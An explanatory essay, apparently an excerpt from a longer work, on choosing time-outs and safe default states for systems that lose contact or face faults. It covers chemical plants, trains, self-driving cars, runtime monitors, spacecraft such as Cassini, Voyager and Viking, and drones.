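A time limit that is too short causes false trips into the safe state during ordinary interruptions, while one that is too long lets the system keep acting on permission or information that may no longer be valid. Limits for similar jobs vary widely. The message latency monitor has a limit of 40 seconds on aircraft equipped for European data link, but New Zealand's oceanic controllers set it to 300 seconds.

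The longest acceptable time limit depends on how quickly a hazard develops, and the shortest practical one depends on how long ordinary interruptions last. If a hazard can develop before an ordinary interruption ends, no time limit will work, and the designer has to change the machine, the link or the safe state.

### How quickly a hazard develops

In oil refineries and chemical plants, engineers start from the process safety time. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives the definition from IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for these industries: the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. This time depends only on the process, so a faster valve doesn't lengthen it. The designer has to specify how quickly each safety function brings the process to a safe state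 within that time, according to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from the equipment users' association EEMUA, adds that the system should respond quickly enough even in the worst conditions.

Suppose that the controller of a cooling pump tests itself regularly and sends a heartbeat as long as it passes. In the worst case, it fails just after a test. Let *d* be the interval between tests, *W* the time-out after which a monitor reacts to missing heartbeats, *R* the time needed to reach the safe state, and *P* the process safety time. The design works only if

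*d* + *W* + *R* < *P*

Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a similar condition from the general standard, IEC 61508, which adds the test interval to the time needed for the safety action.

For example, a vessel might overheat 120 seconds after its cooling pump fails. The controller tests itself every 5 seconds, and the valve that stops the reaction takes 20 seconds to close. The vessel then keeps getting hotter for another 15 seconds, and IEC 61511 requires designers to allow for such a lag. *R* is therefore 20 + 15 = 35 seconds, and the time-out must be shorter than 120 − 5 − 35 = 80 seconds.

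Most designers would leave a margin because equipment gets slower as valves begin to stick and deposits build up on sensors. A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half of the process safety time, which in this example would reduce the time-out to less than 20 seconds. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary". Reserving half the time allows for a slowdown of about 7 per cent a year, compounded over ten years. That is far too much for an electrical switch, but it may be about right for a valve that handles a dirty liquid. For a valve on a clean liquid, Dearden suggests assuming 2 per cent a year. The 20-second valve would then take about 24 seconds after ten years, so the time-out would have to be shorter than about 76 seconds instead of 80.

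Dearden also counts the process safety time from when the safety function should trip, rather than from the original failure as in the standard, because it may be impossible to tell when that failure began. Two engineers using the same term can therefore arrive at different limits for the same vessel.

The equivalent for cars is the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262 defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024).

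This interval can be less than a second. Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, calculated what happens if automatic steering fails on a bend. The wheels return to the centre, and the car drives straight on until it touches the lane marking. At 100 kilometres an hour on a gentle motorway bend, this takes 0.99 seconds. The car needs about 0.5 seconds to settle after a backup starts to steer, so the backup has 0.49 seconds to take over. In a second case, the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour but has less time because the bend is much tighter. It reaches the marking after 0.74 seconds, which leaves the backup 0.24 seconds.

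Kaihara and colleagues solved this with a second controller that constantly performs the same calculations as the first. It can detect a failure and take over within 10 milliseconds. A person would be far too slow, and some automated cars allow ten seconds for a handover to the driver. A handover to a remote operator also depends on the link. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes an onboard monitor that can pass control of a delivery vehicle to a remote operator, but the concept assumes a fast network with little delay.

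All these figures depend on what counts as the hazardous event. Kaihara and colleagues chose the moment the car touches the lane marking, although on an empty road it could cross the marking without hitting anything. According to Jones and colleagues, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but judge subjectively when the hazard begins. They propose a score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility, and the hazard begins when the score passes a threshold. This would make the results easier to reproduce, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

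### False trips on a high-speed train

Suppose that a train travelling at 300 kilometres an hour loses radio contact ten times a day, for 5 seconds on average. Suppose also that the lengths of these gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones increasingly rare. The share of gaps that last longer than a time-out of *W* seconds is then

*e*^(−*W*/5)

where *e* is about 2.718. If the train brakes whenever a gap outlasts the time-out, the designer can compare two limits:

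| Time-out | Distance covered meanwhile | Gaps that last longer | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1.67 km | 1.8% | One every five or six days |
| 40 seconds | 3.33 km | 0.03% | One every ten months |

Doubling the limit makes false trips about 55 times rarer, but the train may run another 1.67 kilometres on old information. The longer limit looks like a bargain for one train. On a railway with 100 such trains, it would still cause a false trip about every three days. (German lines also use 40 seconds for T_NVCONTACT, the limit on radio silence in the European Train Control System.)

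Real gaps tend to cluster, because a train may lose contact in the same valley on every journey or pass several faulty masts in a row. Some are also much longer than the rest. Suppose one gap in a hundred is caused by a valley or faulty masts, and these gaps last 60 seconds on average. The overall average rises from 5 seconds to only 5.55. With a 20-second limit, the train now has a false trip every four days, which is not much worse than before. With a 40-second limit, it has one every 18 days instead of every ten months.

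A designer who knows only the average gap could therefore be wrong by a factor of 16 about the longer limit. Records of the longest gaps and where they happened are much more useful. Averages also don't show correlated failures, as with Waymo's requests during the blackout. If a mast fails, for example, all the trains nearby may brake within the same minute.

### What the limit costs in safety and in delay

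American railways use positive train control (PTC), which brakes a train automatically to prevent collisions, excessive speed and entry into work zones. The planners of an early version intended to allow 120 seconds without communication, which raised safety concerns. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Communication Timeout and Latency Effect on Positive Train Control System* (2008) reports how changing the limit affected a risk model's results. The model covered an Illinois corridor with about nine trains a day, some running at up to 110 miles an hour.

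With the planned settings, the modelled cost of accidents was $2.73 million over ten years. Reducing the time-out to 20 seconds lowered that cost by 0.14 per cent, and extending it to 360 seconds raised it by 0.31 per cent, or about $8,500. Doubling message latency from 10 seconds to 20 had a larger effect, raising the cost by 1.44 per cent, or about $39,000. This is probably because latency delays every message, while the time-out matters only when contact fails.

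The analysts had expected safety to determine the longest acceptable time-out, but they concluded that capacity, delays and cost might be better reasons for choosing one on this corridor. The result makes sense for a quiet line, because a long time-out contributes to an accident only if contact fails and a new danger arises within the same few minutes. But the two events are not always independent, since a storm that washes away the track may also bring down the radio mast. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Analysis of Communication Timeout and Latency in a Positive Train Control* (2008), which covers the first phase of the work, warns that the findings might not apply to lines with more traffic, more unequipped trains or several main tracks. It also notes that many of the figures for PTC were uncertain because the system had seen so little use.

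False trips mostly cost time. Daniel Brod and Daniel Alexander estimated this cost in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Communication Failures and Their Impacts*. They simulated 38 trains a day on three connected lines north and west of Fort Worth, Texas, and introduced failures on two of the three simulated days. The failures forced trains to stop or slow down, and trains without working PTC then continued at reduced speed under backup rules. The table gives the change in average speed for each type of train (intermodal trains carry containers and trailers):

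| What failed | Freight | Intermodal | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment or crew procedure on single trains, later restored | −0.6% | +1.7% | +3.6% |
| Equipment or crew procedure on single trains, never restored | −3.9% | +2.7% | +0.9% |
| Radio base stations | −9.0% | −13.8% | −1.4% |
| Control offices | −2.1% | −10.8% | +1.8% |

Average speeds fell in seven of the twelve cases, by 0.6 to 13.8 per cent. In the other five they rose, because delayed trains left track free for trains elsewhere. The base-station failures were the most disruptive, since each affected every train in the area for 3 to 3½ hours. They added 89 minutes to the average delay of intermodal trains.

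Brod and Alexander chose the failures in advance, so their results can't show how often a railway should expect such delays. The base-station failures lasted much longer than any time-out considered for the Illinois corridor. In a three-hour outage, extending the limit from 20 seconds to six minutes would have postponed the slowdown by less than six minutes. A longer limit keeps short communication gaps from triggering the fail-safe unnecessarily, but for long outages a railway needs a second base station or backup rules that let trains run faster.

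### The point of no return

A time limit is useless if the system can no longer reach its safe state when the limit expires. The point of no return is the last condition from which the system can still reach that state, and it depends on speed and direction as well as position. For example, a train travelling at 300 kilometres an hour needs about 6.9 kilometres to stop if it slows by half a metre per second every second. If a landslide blocks the line, the train's point of no return is that far before the landslide.

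If the train receives its last message just before the landslide, it needs at least 8.6 kilometres of clear track at that moment with a 20-second time-out, and at least 10.3 kilometres with a 40-second one. A longer limit therefore means the decision has to be made earlier, when the train may have no indication of trouble.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a monitor that checks only the next moment will react too late, because a moving machine has inertia. For example, a car moving at 20 metres a second may need 40 metres to stop. If its computer makes a decision every half second, the car travels 10 metres between decisions. A computer that checks only for collisions in the next half second won't react to an obstacle until the car is 10 metres away, which is 30 metres past the last point where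 it could have stopped in time.

The computer should check whether the car could still stop if it drove on for another half second. This means the car must begin to brake as soon as the obstacle is less than 50 metres away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method. Engineers first work out the set of recoverable states, from which a backup controller can keep the system safe. They then shrink this set by the largest change that can happen in one time step, which is 10 metres for this car. The backup takes over as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

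### The Simplex architecture

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts of the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks whether the machine is about to cross the safety boundary, and if so, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. The high-performance controller can be too complex to verify fully, such as a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the simple controller.

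If the engineers draw the boundary too cautiously, the simple controller will often take over unnecessarily. If they rely on an inaccurate model of the machine, it may take over too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested both problems with a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering commands for three seconds to drive the robot away from its path, and measured how far it strayed.

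The monitor made a decision every 0.05 seconds. In the first 4,000 simulated runs, the robot moved exactly as the engineers' model predicted, and looking one step ahead was enough. The largest deviation was 0.982 metres. Jäger and colleagues then used a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels and noisy sensors. With the same one-step look-ahead, the largest deviations were between 1.8 and 3.3 metres, depending on the settings. The mathematical guarantee no longer held because the robot no longer moved as the model predicted.

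Looking 0.5 seconds ahead kept the robot within the limit again. It strayed at most 0.81 metres from a circular path and 0.89 metres from a harder one. But these figures come from only ten runs per setting, and Jäger and colleagues found the 0.5 seconds by trying several values. A slippery pavement might require looking further ahead. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead kept the robot within half a metre of the circular path, but the simple controller also took over earlier.

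Adding a second backup controller let the main controller stay in control further from the path. One backup was slow but could recover from larger errors, and the other was faster but needed to start closer to the path. With only the fast one, a backup took over at an average of 0.39 metres from the path. With both, this happened at 0.44 metres, because the slow backup could start the recovery and the fast one could finish it. The monitor's calculations took at most 4.13 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond step, so the extra choice added little computing time.

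*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the architecture's guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safety controller run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three run on one computer and it crashes, the boundary can't protect the machine, which then needs a separate watchdog or a mechanical default such as an air brake.

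### Fail-safe motion planning

On a busy road, the point of no return changes whenever another car moves, so engineers can't easily calculate it in advance. In fail-safe motion planning, the car's computer instead finds a new way to stop at every step. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists work on this by Magdici and Althoff from 2016 and by Pek and Althoff from 2018 and 2021.

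Suppose a car has a verified plan to drive on for one second and then brake to a stop. During that second, the computer plans the next second of driving and a new stop after it. It checks whether the car could collide with any other road user on the new plan, given assumptions about how fast the others can accelerate, brake and turn.

If the new plan passes the check in time, the car keeps driving and the new stop replaces the old one. If the new plan fails the check, or the computer doesn't finish in time, the car follows the old plan and brakes.

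A verified plan thus works like a one-second lease that the computer must keep renewing. The designer doesn't have to guess a time-out, because the permission ends exactly when the car must begin its stored stop. A slow computer may cause an unnecessary stop, but it cannot make the car begin that stop too late.

Mehmood and colleagues apply the same reasoning in their Black-Box Simplex architecture and prove that it works. The system starts with a plan that will stay safe indefinitely and replaces it only with another such plan, so it has a safe plan at every step. Neither the main controller nor the backup has to be reliable, because the monitor checks every plan before accepting it.

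One test used simulated F-16 fighters flying from different points on a circle towards its centre. With three aircraft, neural networks that give instructions for avoiding collisions let two come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. When the monitor enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pair stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. A fighter can't stop in the air, so the first stored plan had all the aircraft flying in circles.

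The monitor also made some routes more direct. In a test with four aircraft, the neural networks avoided a collision without help, but they took wide detours that kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. With the monitor, the aircraft came within 1,600 feet of each other, because the monitor changed the planned routes only as much as the limit required.

The half-foot margin with 15 aircraft is slim, because an aircraft flying at 807 feet a second covers that distance in less than a thousandth of a second. The margin held because the monitor predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them. In real flight, wind or a small position error could eliminate it, although the aircraft would still be far outside the 500 feet. Mehmood and colleagues included uncertainty in a separate test with seven simulated ground robots, where the monitor's check took about 2 milliseconds on a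 laptop.

For a car, the guarantee can fail if the road is icier than assumed, if the sensors miss a cyclist behind a van, or if another driver does something the assumptions rule out. It also fails if the planned stop is on a level crossing, because the car can't safely stay there. A designer can make the assumptions more cautious, but the computer will then reject more plans and the car will brake more often. If every plan had to be safe even when any nearby car might swerve at any moment, the computer would reject almost every plan in heavy traffic, and the car would rarely set off.

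## What does a spacecraft do when nobody can answer in time?

A spacecraft's default state has to keep it working and let people on Earth make contact again. A driverless car that runs out of safe plans can brake and stay still until somebody reaches it, but a spacecraft can't stop, nobody can go out to it, and radio signals may take hours to reach the engineers who could help.

Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives an example from Cassini, the Saturn probe run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). To raise the pressure in its tanks, Cassini opened a valve from a high-pressure gas supply and then closed it. If the valve failed to close, the pressure could become catastrophic before the first abnormal reading reached Earth, because signals took well over an hour to arrive. Any reply would have taken just as long to travel back.

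JPL's rule is that a spacecraft should handle a fault itself only if a response from the ground isn't feasible or practical, or if the fault needs action within a set time. People handle all other faults, and they also diagnose every fault and return the craft to normal operation, even after the craft has handled a fault itself. In terms of the delays described earlier, the spacecraft should handle a fault itself if the process safety time *P* is shorter than the total delay *T* of an exchange with Earth.

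*T* can be much longer than the signal's travel time, because engineers don't monitor a probe continuously. Morgan calls continuous monitoring impractical, since staff are expensive and so is time on the Deep Space Network, NASA's large radio antennas around the world. If a fault occurs just after a contact session, engineers may not find out until the next one.

To keep the onboard software predictable, its designers assume that only one fault happens at a time and that any further alarms during the response are symptoms of it. They aren't usually required to protect the craft against its operators' mistakes, although such mistakes cut off contact with both Voyager 2 and Viking Lander 1.

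### Safe mode

Most JPL spacecraft have a general-purpose response called safe mode, which puts the craft in a predictable condition while people work out what is wrong:

- **Power.** The craft turns off its science instruments and everything else it can do without.
- **Attitude.** It turns to an orientation in which no part gets too hot or too cold.
- **Hardware.** It puts its equipment into a safe configuration.
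- **Radio.** It switches to a low-gain antenna, which has a wide beam and doesn't need accurate pointing. The signal is weaker, so Cassini also reduced its data rates.
- **Sequence.** It ends the current sequence, the stored list of commands that it was carrying out.

The first three steps keep the state tolerable for longer, and the fourth improves the ground team's chance of making contact. Ending the sequence leaves the craft without authority to continue its planned activities until people send new instructions.

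Onboard monitors compare measurements with preset limits and start these responses when a measurement is out of range. Some require several abnormal readings in a row, so that a brief disturbance doesn't trigger a response.

Safe mode runs on the main computer, so it can't start if the computer has no power. Cassini therefore had a simpler default to restore power first. A short circuit in one of its three nuclear generators could have pulled down the voltage throughout the craft. In that case the power system would have isolated all three generators, turned off non-essential equipment, restored the voltage and switched the essential equipment back on. The main computer could then have reconnected the two good generators and entered safe mode.

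### Cassini's command-loss response

None of this helps if the craft can no longer receive commands. Cassini therefore had a countdown that any command from Earth reset to its starting value, usually several days. It worked like a watchdog timer, except that it monitored the radio link and not the computer. When the countdown reached zero, the craft did the following:

1. **Safe mode.** It entered safe mode and pointed its large high-gain antenna at the Sun. (Seen from Saturn, the Earth is never more than about six degrees from the Sun.) It then waited 15 hours for a command.
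2. **Radio hardware.** It swapped one set of radio units for their backups and waited another five to seven hours.
3. **Further combinations.** It went on to other radio units, antennas and orientations, with a similar wait after each change.
4. **Computer.** It switched to its second main computer and started again.

As soon as a command arrived, the response stopped, the countdown restarted and the craft stayed in the configuration that had worked.

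Suppose the countdown is five days, the receiver fails just after a command, and the second hardware swap fixes it. The craft enters safe mode after five days, makes the first swap 15 hours later and the second up to seven hours after that. Engineers can't get a command through until almost six days after the failure. A shorter countdown would let engineers regain contact sooner, but would also put a healthy craft into safe mode whenever the team sent nothing for a few days.

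The design treats silence as a sign that the craft's own equipment has failed, although a broken antenna on Earth or radio interference can also cause silence. A false alarm only interrupts the science for a while, whereas ignoring a real failure could end the mission.

The waits also have to suit the distance. Five hours is enough for a signal to travel from Saturn to Earth and a command to travel back. Voyager 1 is now a light-day away, so a seven-hour wait would end long before anyone on Earth could detect the effect of the last change. The team could keep sending commands in the hope that one arrived during the right interval, but couldn't adapt them to the craft's latest configuration.

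JPL designs the command-loss response to repeat until a command arrives. The software disables every other fault response after its final action, so that a false alarm can't keep it running forever. People can still take over by radio if one of those responses stops without curing the fault, but nobody could restart the command-loss response if it stopped while the spacecraft still couldn't receive commands. Another round does little harm by comparison, and it may succeed if the trouble was interference or a fault on Earth.

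### Orbit insertions and landings

Entering safe mode is the wrong response when a craft has only one chance to act. A probe that arrives at Saturn must fire its engine to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it turns off its equipment and waits for instructions, it flies past. For critical events like this, JPL's rules require the fault response to complete the event on time, and the craft's safety has lower priority until then.

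During a critical event, the craft is fail-operational, meaning that it still responds to faults but carries on with the manoeuvre. If a fault would interfere with the manoeuvre, the critical sequence pauses while the response runs and then resumes automatically. An ordinary sequence that the craft has cancelled stays cancelled until people intervene. Engineers can also turn off individual fault monitors before an event if the responses they trigger would do more harm than good.

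A pause is acceptable only if the manoeuvre can start late. If an engine burn can begin up to 10 minutes late and a fault response takes 15, the designers have to shorten the response or find another way to keep the burn on time.

The team approves a critical sequence when it sends it to the craft, often long before the sequence runs. The team can still cancel it later, but if signals take time *L* to travel each way, the cancellation must leave Earth at least *L* before the manoeuvre. The newest data the team has by then are already *L* old, so the last possible decision is based on the craft's condition at least 2*L* before the manoeuvre, which at Saturn is well over two hours.

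A spacecraft landing on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. The descent through the atmosphere takes about seven minutes, and when the Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth. By the time controllers learned that it had entered the atmosphere, it had been on the ground for about four minutes. If the craft had needed permission to open its parachute, the reply would have arrived about 22 minutes after the request. It also had no safe state in which to wait, because it was falling. Waiting during a landing would lose the whole mission, so under the decision rule for acting on silence, the craft should continue even when something seems wrong.

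### Voyager 2's pointing error

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023). The probe was about 19.9 billion kilometres away, so the centre of its radio beam missed Earth by nearly 700 million kilometres. The probe could not receive commands or send data to Earth.

Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointing at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistaken pointing command. The resets run on a schedule, so they don't depend on the craft detecting a fault. They limit how long a bad pointing command can last, much as an expiry date limits how long a lost key card works.

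The team tried to restore contact sooner. By 1 August, several antennas on Earth had detected the probe's carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally carries its data. The signal was too faint to yield data, but it showed that the probe was still operating. The station at Canberra in Australia then sent what JPL called an interstellar "shout", a command to turn the antenna back. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and controllers had to wait 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. Data began arriving again on 4 August, 72 days before the scheduled reset. JPL had warned that the attempt might fail, but failure would only have meant waiting for the reset.

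### The loss of Viking Lander 1

Viking Lander 1 also had a backup, but the backup couldn't correct the mistake that cut the lander off. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) reports that the lander had been on Mars since 1976 and that one of its two radio receivers had failed. The other worked only through the high-gain antenna, so the lander needed a stored pointing program, valid until 1994, to receive commands as well as to send data.

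In January 1982 engineers added an automatic transmission in case the lander's second receiver also failed. If the lander received nothing during eight contact sessions in a row, or about two months, it would start sending its data without a command.

On 19 November 1982 a ground station sent commands for a new way of charging the lander's ageing batteries. The lander stored them in the part of its memory that held the antenna-pointing data. Engineers never received the next signal they expected. (A NASA mission page dates the loss to 11 November, but the date here follows Mudgway's day-by-day report from the following May.) They first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch, but soon recognised that the new commands had overwritten the pointing data. The antenna kept moving on schedule, but now pointed at Earth only by chance.

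The automatic transmission would have used the same antenna, so it too would have missed Earth. Its designers had planned for a failed receiver, and it might have worked well in that case.

Engineers calculated where the faulty data would make the antenna point and sent commands at about 80 kilowatts, hoping that enough of the signal would reach the antenna from the side. They also wrote software to send 30 commands every 20 minutes, because entering them by hand took too long. They ended the effort in March 1983. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) reports that their one remaining hope was to listen on 5 May for the first automatic transmission. The lander never resumed contact.

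In both cases, people on Earth had accidentally turned the craft's antenna away. The commands to Voyager 2 left its scheduled reset intact, but those to Viking overwrote the data the lander needed to point at Earth again. The instructions and data for a default meant to protect a craft from its operators' mistakes should be stored where routine commands can't overwrite them. A similar memory error later contributed to the loss of the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor.

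### Voyager 1 and MAVEN in 2025 and 2026

The Deep Space Network failed to detect Voyager 1's signal on 18 and 19 October 2026, but the signal was back on the 20th, before engineers had sent any commands to investigate. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the craft's fault protection had turned on their backups, as it is programmed to do. The switch to the backups may have restored contact, but engineers were still investigating the cause when JPL published this account on 29 October.

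A second fault has lasted longer. According to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026), the team learned on 14 November that the probe had stopped sending science and engineering data. Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, reports that the probe was still transmitting a strong carrier signal. A command-loss timer wouldn't detect such a fault, because it tracks only whether commands reach the craft.

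Voyager 1 passed one light-day from Earth on 18 November, so a question and its answer take 48 hours. "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft," said the project manager, Suzanne Dodd. If each step depends on the result of the last, her team can take about 15 steps a month. Engineers traced a similar fault in November 2023 to an onboard computer, and did not restore normal science operations until June 2024. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports no change as of NASA's update of 27 November. The carrier signal shows that the probe still has power and is pointing its antenna at Earth, so the team probably has time to work slowly.

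NASA lost the signal from its Mars orbiter MAVEN on 6 December 2025, after the orbiter passed behind the planet, and never regained contact, according to Xinhua's *NASA ends decade-long Mars mission after spacecraft loss* (2026). NASA later recovered a brief fragment of data from recordings of the orbiter's radio signal. The fragment showed that MAVEN was in safe mode when it emerged from behind Mars, but was rotating unusually fast. NASA's review board concluded that the rotation had drained the batteries, which left the communications system without power. NASA announced the end of the mission on 3 June 2026.

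MAVEN's software had started safe mode, but the craft hadn't reached the steady orientation that safe mode is supposed to produce. Because it was spinning, its solar panels presumably couldn't face the Sun for long enough to keep the batteries charged. The team would have had to diagnose and stop the spin before the batteries ran down, with almost no data. Distance was not the main obstacle, since radio signals reach Mars in less than 25 minutes. When NASA ended the mission, the review board had not yet found the root cause, so it isn't clear whether a different safe mode could have saved the orbiter.

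### Spacecraft with people on board

NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to be capable of "autonomous operation" of any function whose loss would be catastrophic. A crew can respond to a fault without waiting for a signal from Earth, but NASA doesn't rely on the crew being able to respond. *HR-39*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, explains this rule, which is requirement 4.3.9 of the standard NASA-STD-8719.29.

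According to the rationale for NASA's standard, a spacecraft must be able to make itself safe without help from the ground or the crew if communication fails or the crew is unavailable or incapacitated. The standard's wording is looser because NASA defines "autonomous" as independent of Earth, so a valve that an astronaut has to close by hand might seem to qualify. The stricter reading in the rationale makes sense because one fault can both create the danger and disable the crew. If a cabin leaks air, for example, the astronauts may lose consciousness before they can close the valve.

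A crewed craft also can't save power as freely as Cassini could. It can turn off its experiments, but the equipment that supplies breathable air has to keep running while the crew is inside.

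## What do drones and driverless cars do when they lose contact?

An airliner in cloud can't stop and wait for instructions, and its crew can't see other aircraft nearby. If its radio fails, the safest thing the pilot can do is fly as controllers expect. Section 91.185 of the US aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *IFR operations*, fixes the route, altitude and timing in advance, so controllers can keep other traffic out of the way without hearing from the pilot.

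### The rule for crewed aircraft

In clear weather, the rule is that a pilot who loses contact keeps flying by sight and lands as soon as practicable. Controllers may not know which airport she will choose, but she and other pilots can see each other's aircraft.

In cloud, she flies the first of these routes that exists:

1. The route in her last clearance. If a controller was steering her by radar, she flies straight to the point, route or airway the controller had named.
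2. The route that controllers had told her to expect.
3. The route in her flight plan.

For each stretch of the route, she flies at the highest of three altitudes: the one controllers last assigned, the one they told her to expect, and the minimum for flying on instruments there. Suppose controllers last assigned her 5,000 feet and didn't tell her to expect any other altitude. If the next stretch crosses hills where the minimum is 7,000 feet, she climbs to 7,000 to cross them and then returns to 5,000.

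Many clearances end at a point short of the destination. If the controller said to expect a further clearance at 14:20, the pilot leaves that point at 14:20. If the controller gave no such time, she plans her descent to match the arrival time calculated from her flight plan.

According to the FAA's *Section 4. Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, controllers assume that the pilot is following this rule. She may depart from it in an emergency, but controllers can then no longer predict where she will go.

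An air traffic clearance stays valid when the pilot loses contact, much as a North American track warrant stays in effect past its time limit if the crew can't reach the dispatcher. If the clearance lapsed after ten minutes without contact, the pilot would still be in the cloud, and controllers would have no agreed route to keep clear of other aircraft.

### Lost-link procedures for drones

Drone operators call the loss of the command connection between the aircraft and its operator a lost link. FAA's *UAS Lost Link* divides this connection into an uplink, which carries commands to the drone, and a downlink, which carries its status back. If only the uplink fails, the pilot can watch the drone but can't steer it. If only the downlink fails, the drone may still respond to commands, but the pilot has to send them without knowing its current position.

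EASA's *RPAS Command and Control*, a European certification document, advises treating a drone's control link as lost if it performs below the required level for longer than the acceptable time. It also calls for a warning as the link deteriorates, for example near the edge of radio range, so that the pilot can act before contact ends.

Most lost-link procedures start with a timer, and the right limit can depend on what the drone is doing. A manual from the delivery company DroneUp describes a drone that lowers packages on a winch. After 45 seconds without contact, the onboard software sends the drone home if the winch is locked. If it isn't, the software allows another 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, then orders the winch to retract and waits 30 seconds more. The drone therefore starts its return either 45 seconds or at least 105 seconds after losing contact. Flying with a line hanging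 below the drone would presumably be worse than hovering for the extra minute.

When the timer runs out, the drone can hold its position, return, land where it is or deliberately end the flight. Holding gives the link time to recover but uses up the battery, and it doesn't help if a hill is blocking the signal, because the drone stays in the same place.

Returning home usually brings the drone back into radio range, but an obstacle may block the route. A drone that has flown around a crane may hit it on a straight route back. The stored home point may also be out of date. If a drone takes off from a boat and the boat moves on, the drone returns to open water unless somebody has updated the point.

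Wind affects how much battery a drone must keep in reserve to return. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second through the air takes 4 minutes to travel 6 kilometres with a 10-metre-a-second wind behind it, but 20 minutes to fly back against that wind.

Drones that share a radio mast can all lose contact at once and crowd the landing site. If 20 drones return together to a depot that can land one a minute, the last must stay in the air 19 minutes longer than the first. A procedure that works for one vehicle can fail for a fleet, as the confirmation requests from Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout. Sending each drone to a different landing site would shorten the queue, but the operator has to choose and check those sites beforehand.

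Landing at once avoids a longer flight without contact, but the drone may be above a motorway or a school playground. Flight termination, such as cutting the motors, limits how far a failing drone can travel but almost guarantees a crash, so it makes sense mainly over ground the operator knows is empty.

In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its lost-link procedure, and it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. A fail-safe default that depends on software needs to be tested with the link switched off.

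A command to terminate the flight can also fail. In July 2019 a 95-kilogram demonstration drone at Goodwood, in southern England, stopped responding to its pilot. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the kill switch had no effect, and the drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights bound for Gatwick wait to land. When its battery ran out, it crashed about 40 metres from occupied houses. A drone that cuts its own power when it leaves a set area doesn't need a termination command, although its position sensor has to be accurate.

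### What regulators require of drones

For large drones that fly among other aircraft, the American rules follow the principle of 91.185. *UAS Lost Link* defines the lost-link procedure as a set of preprogrammed or predetermined measures, and says that operators must terminate the flight if they can't re-establish the link. *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, a chapter of the FAA's order to controllers, says the procedure should include a route, places to circle, altitudes, communication arrangements and places to end the flight if recovery isn't feasible. Controllers must have this information in its simplest form at the positions that handle the drone.

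That last requirement matters because the procedure may differ from flight to flight. Pilots who lose radio contact follow one national rule, but when a drone loses contact, the controller has to find the document for that flight. One FAA experiment built lost-link routes into instrument flight procedures because the paper certificates that authorised drone flights did not inform controllers effectively. An industry standard, DO-400, offers common procedures comparable to those for radio failure. When Unmanned Airspace reported on it, the FAA had not yet adopted it as official guidance.

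In the United States, a drone can also alert controllers that it has lost its link by sending transponder code 7400. The FAA authorised the code in 2016, and Britain has since adopted it, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*. When Flightradar24 wrote, ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, had not recognised the code, and the European Union had no equivalent for drones. A drone that crosses a border could therefore send a warning that controllers on the other side don't expect.

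Small drones have looser rules. Under Part 107, the main US rule for them, the pilot must make sure the drone would pose no undue hazard if it went out of control for any reason. European product rules require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces risk to others. Neither sets one response for every flight, which is reasonable because landing immediately may be safe over a field but dangerous over a harbour.

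In the United States, small drones must normally stay within the pilot's sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. The FAA published a proposed rule for routine flights beyond that range, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The final version has been under White House review since 10 July 2026. On 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review.

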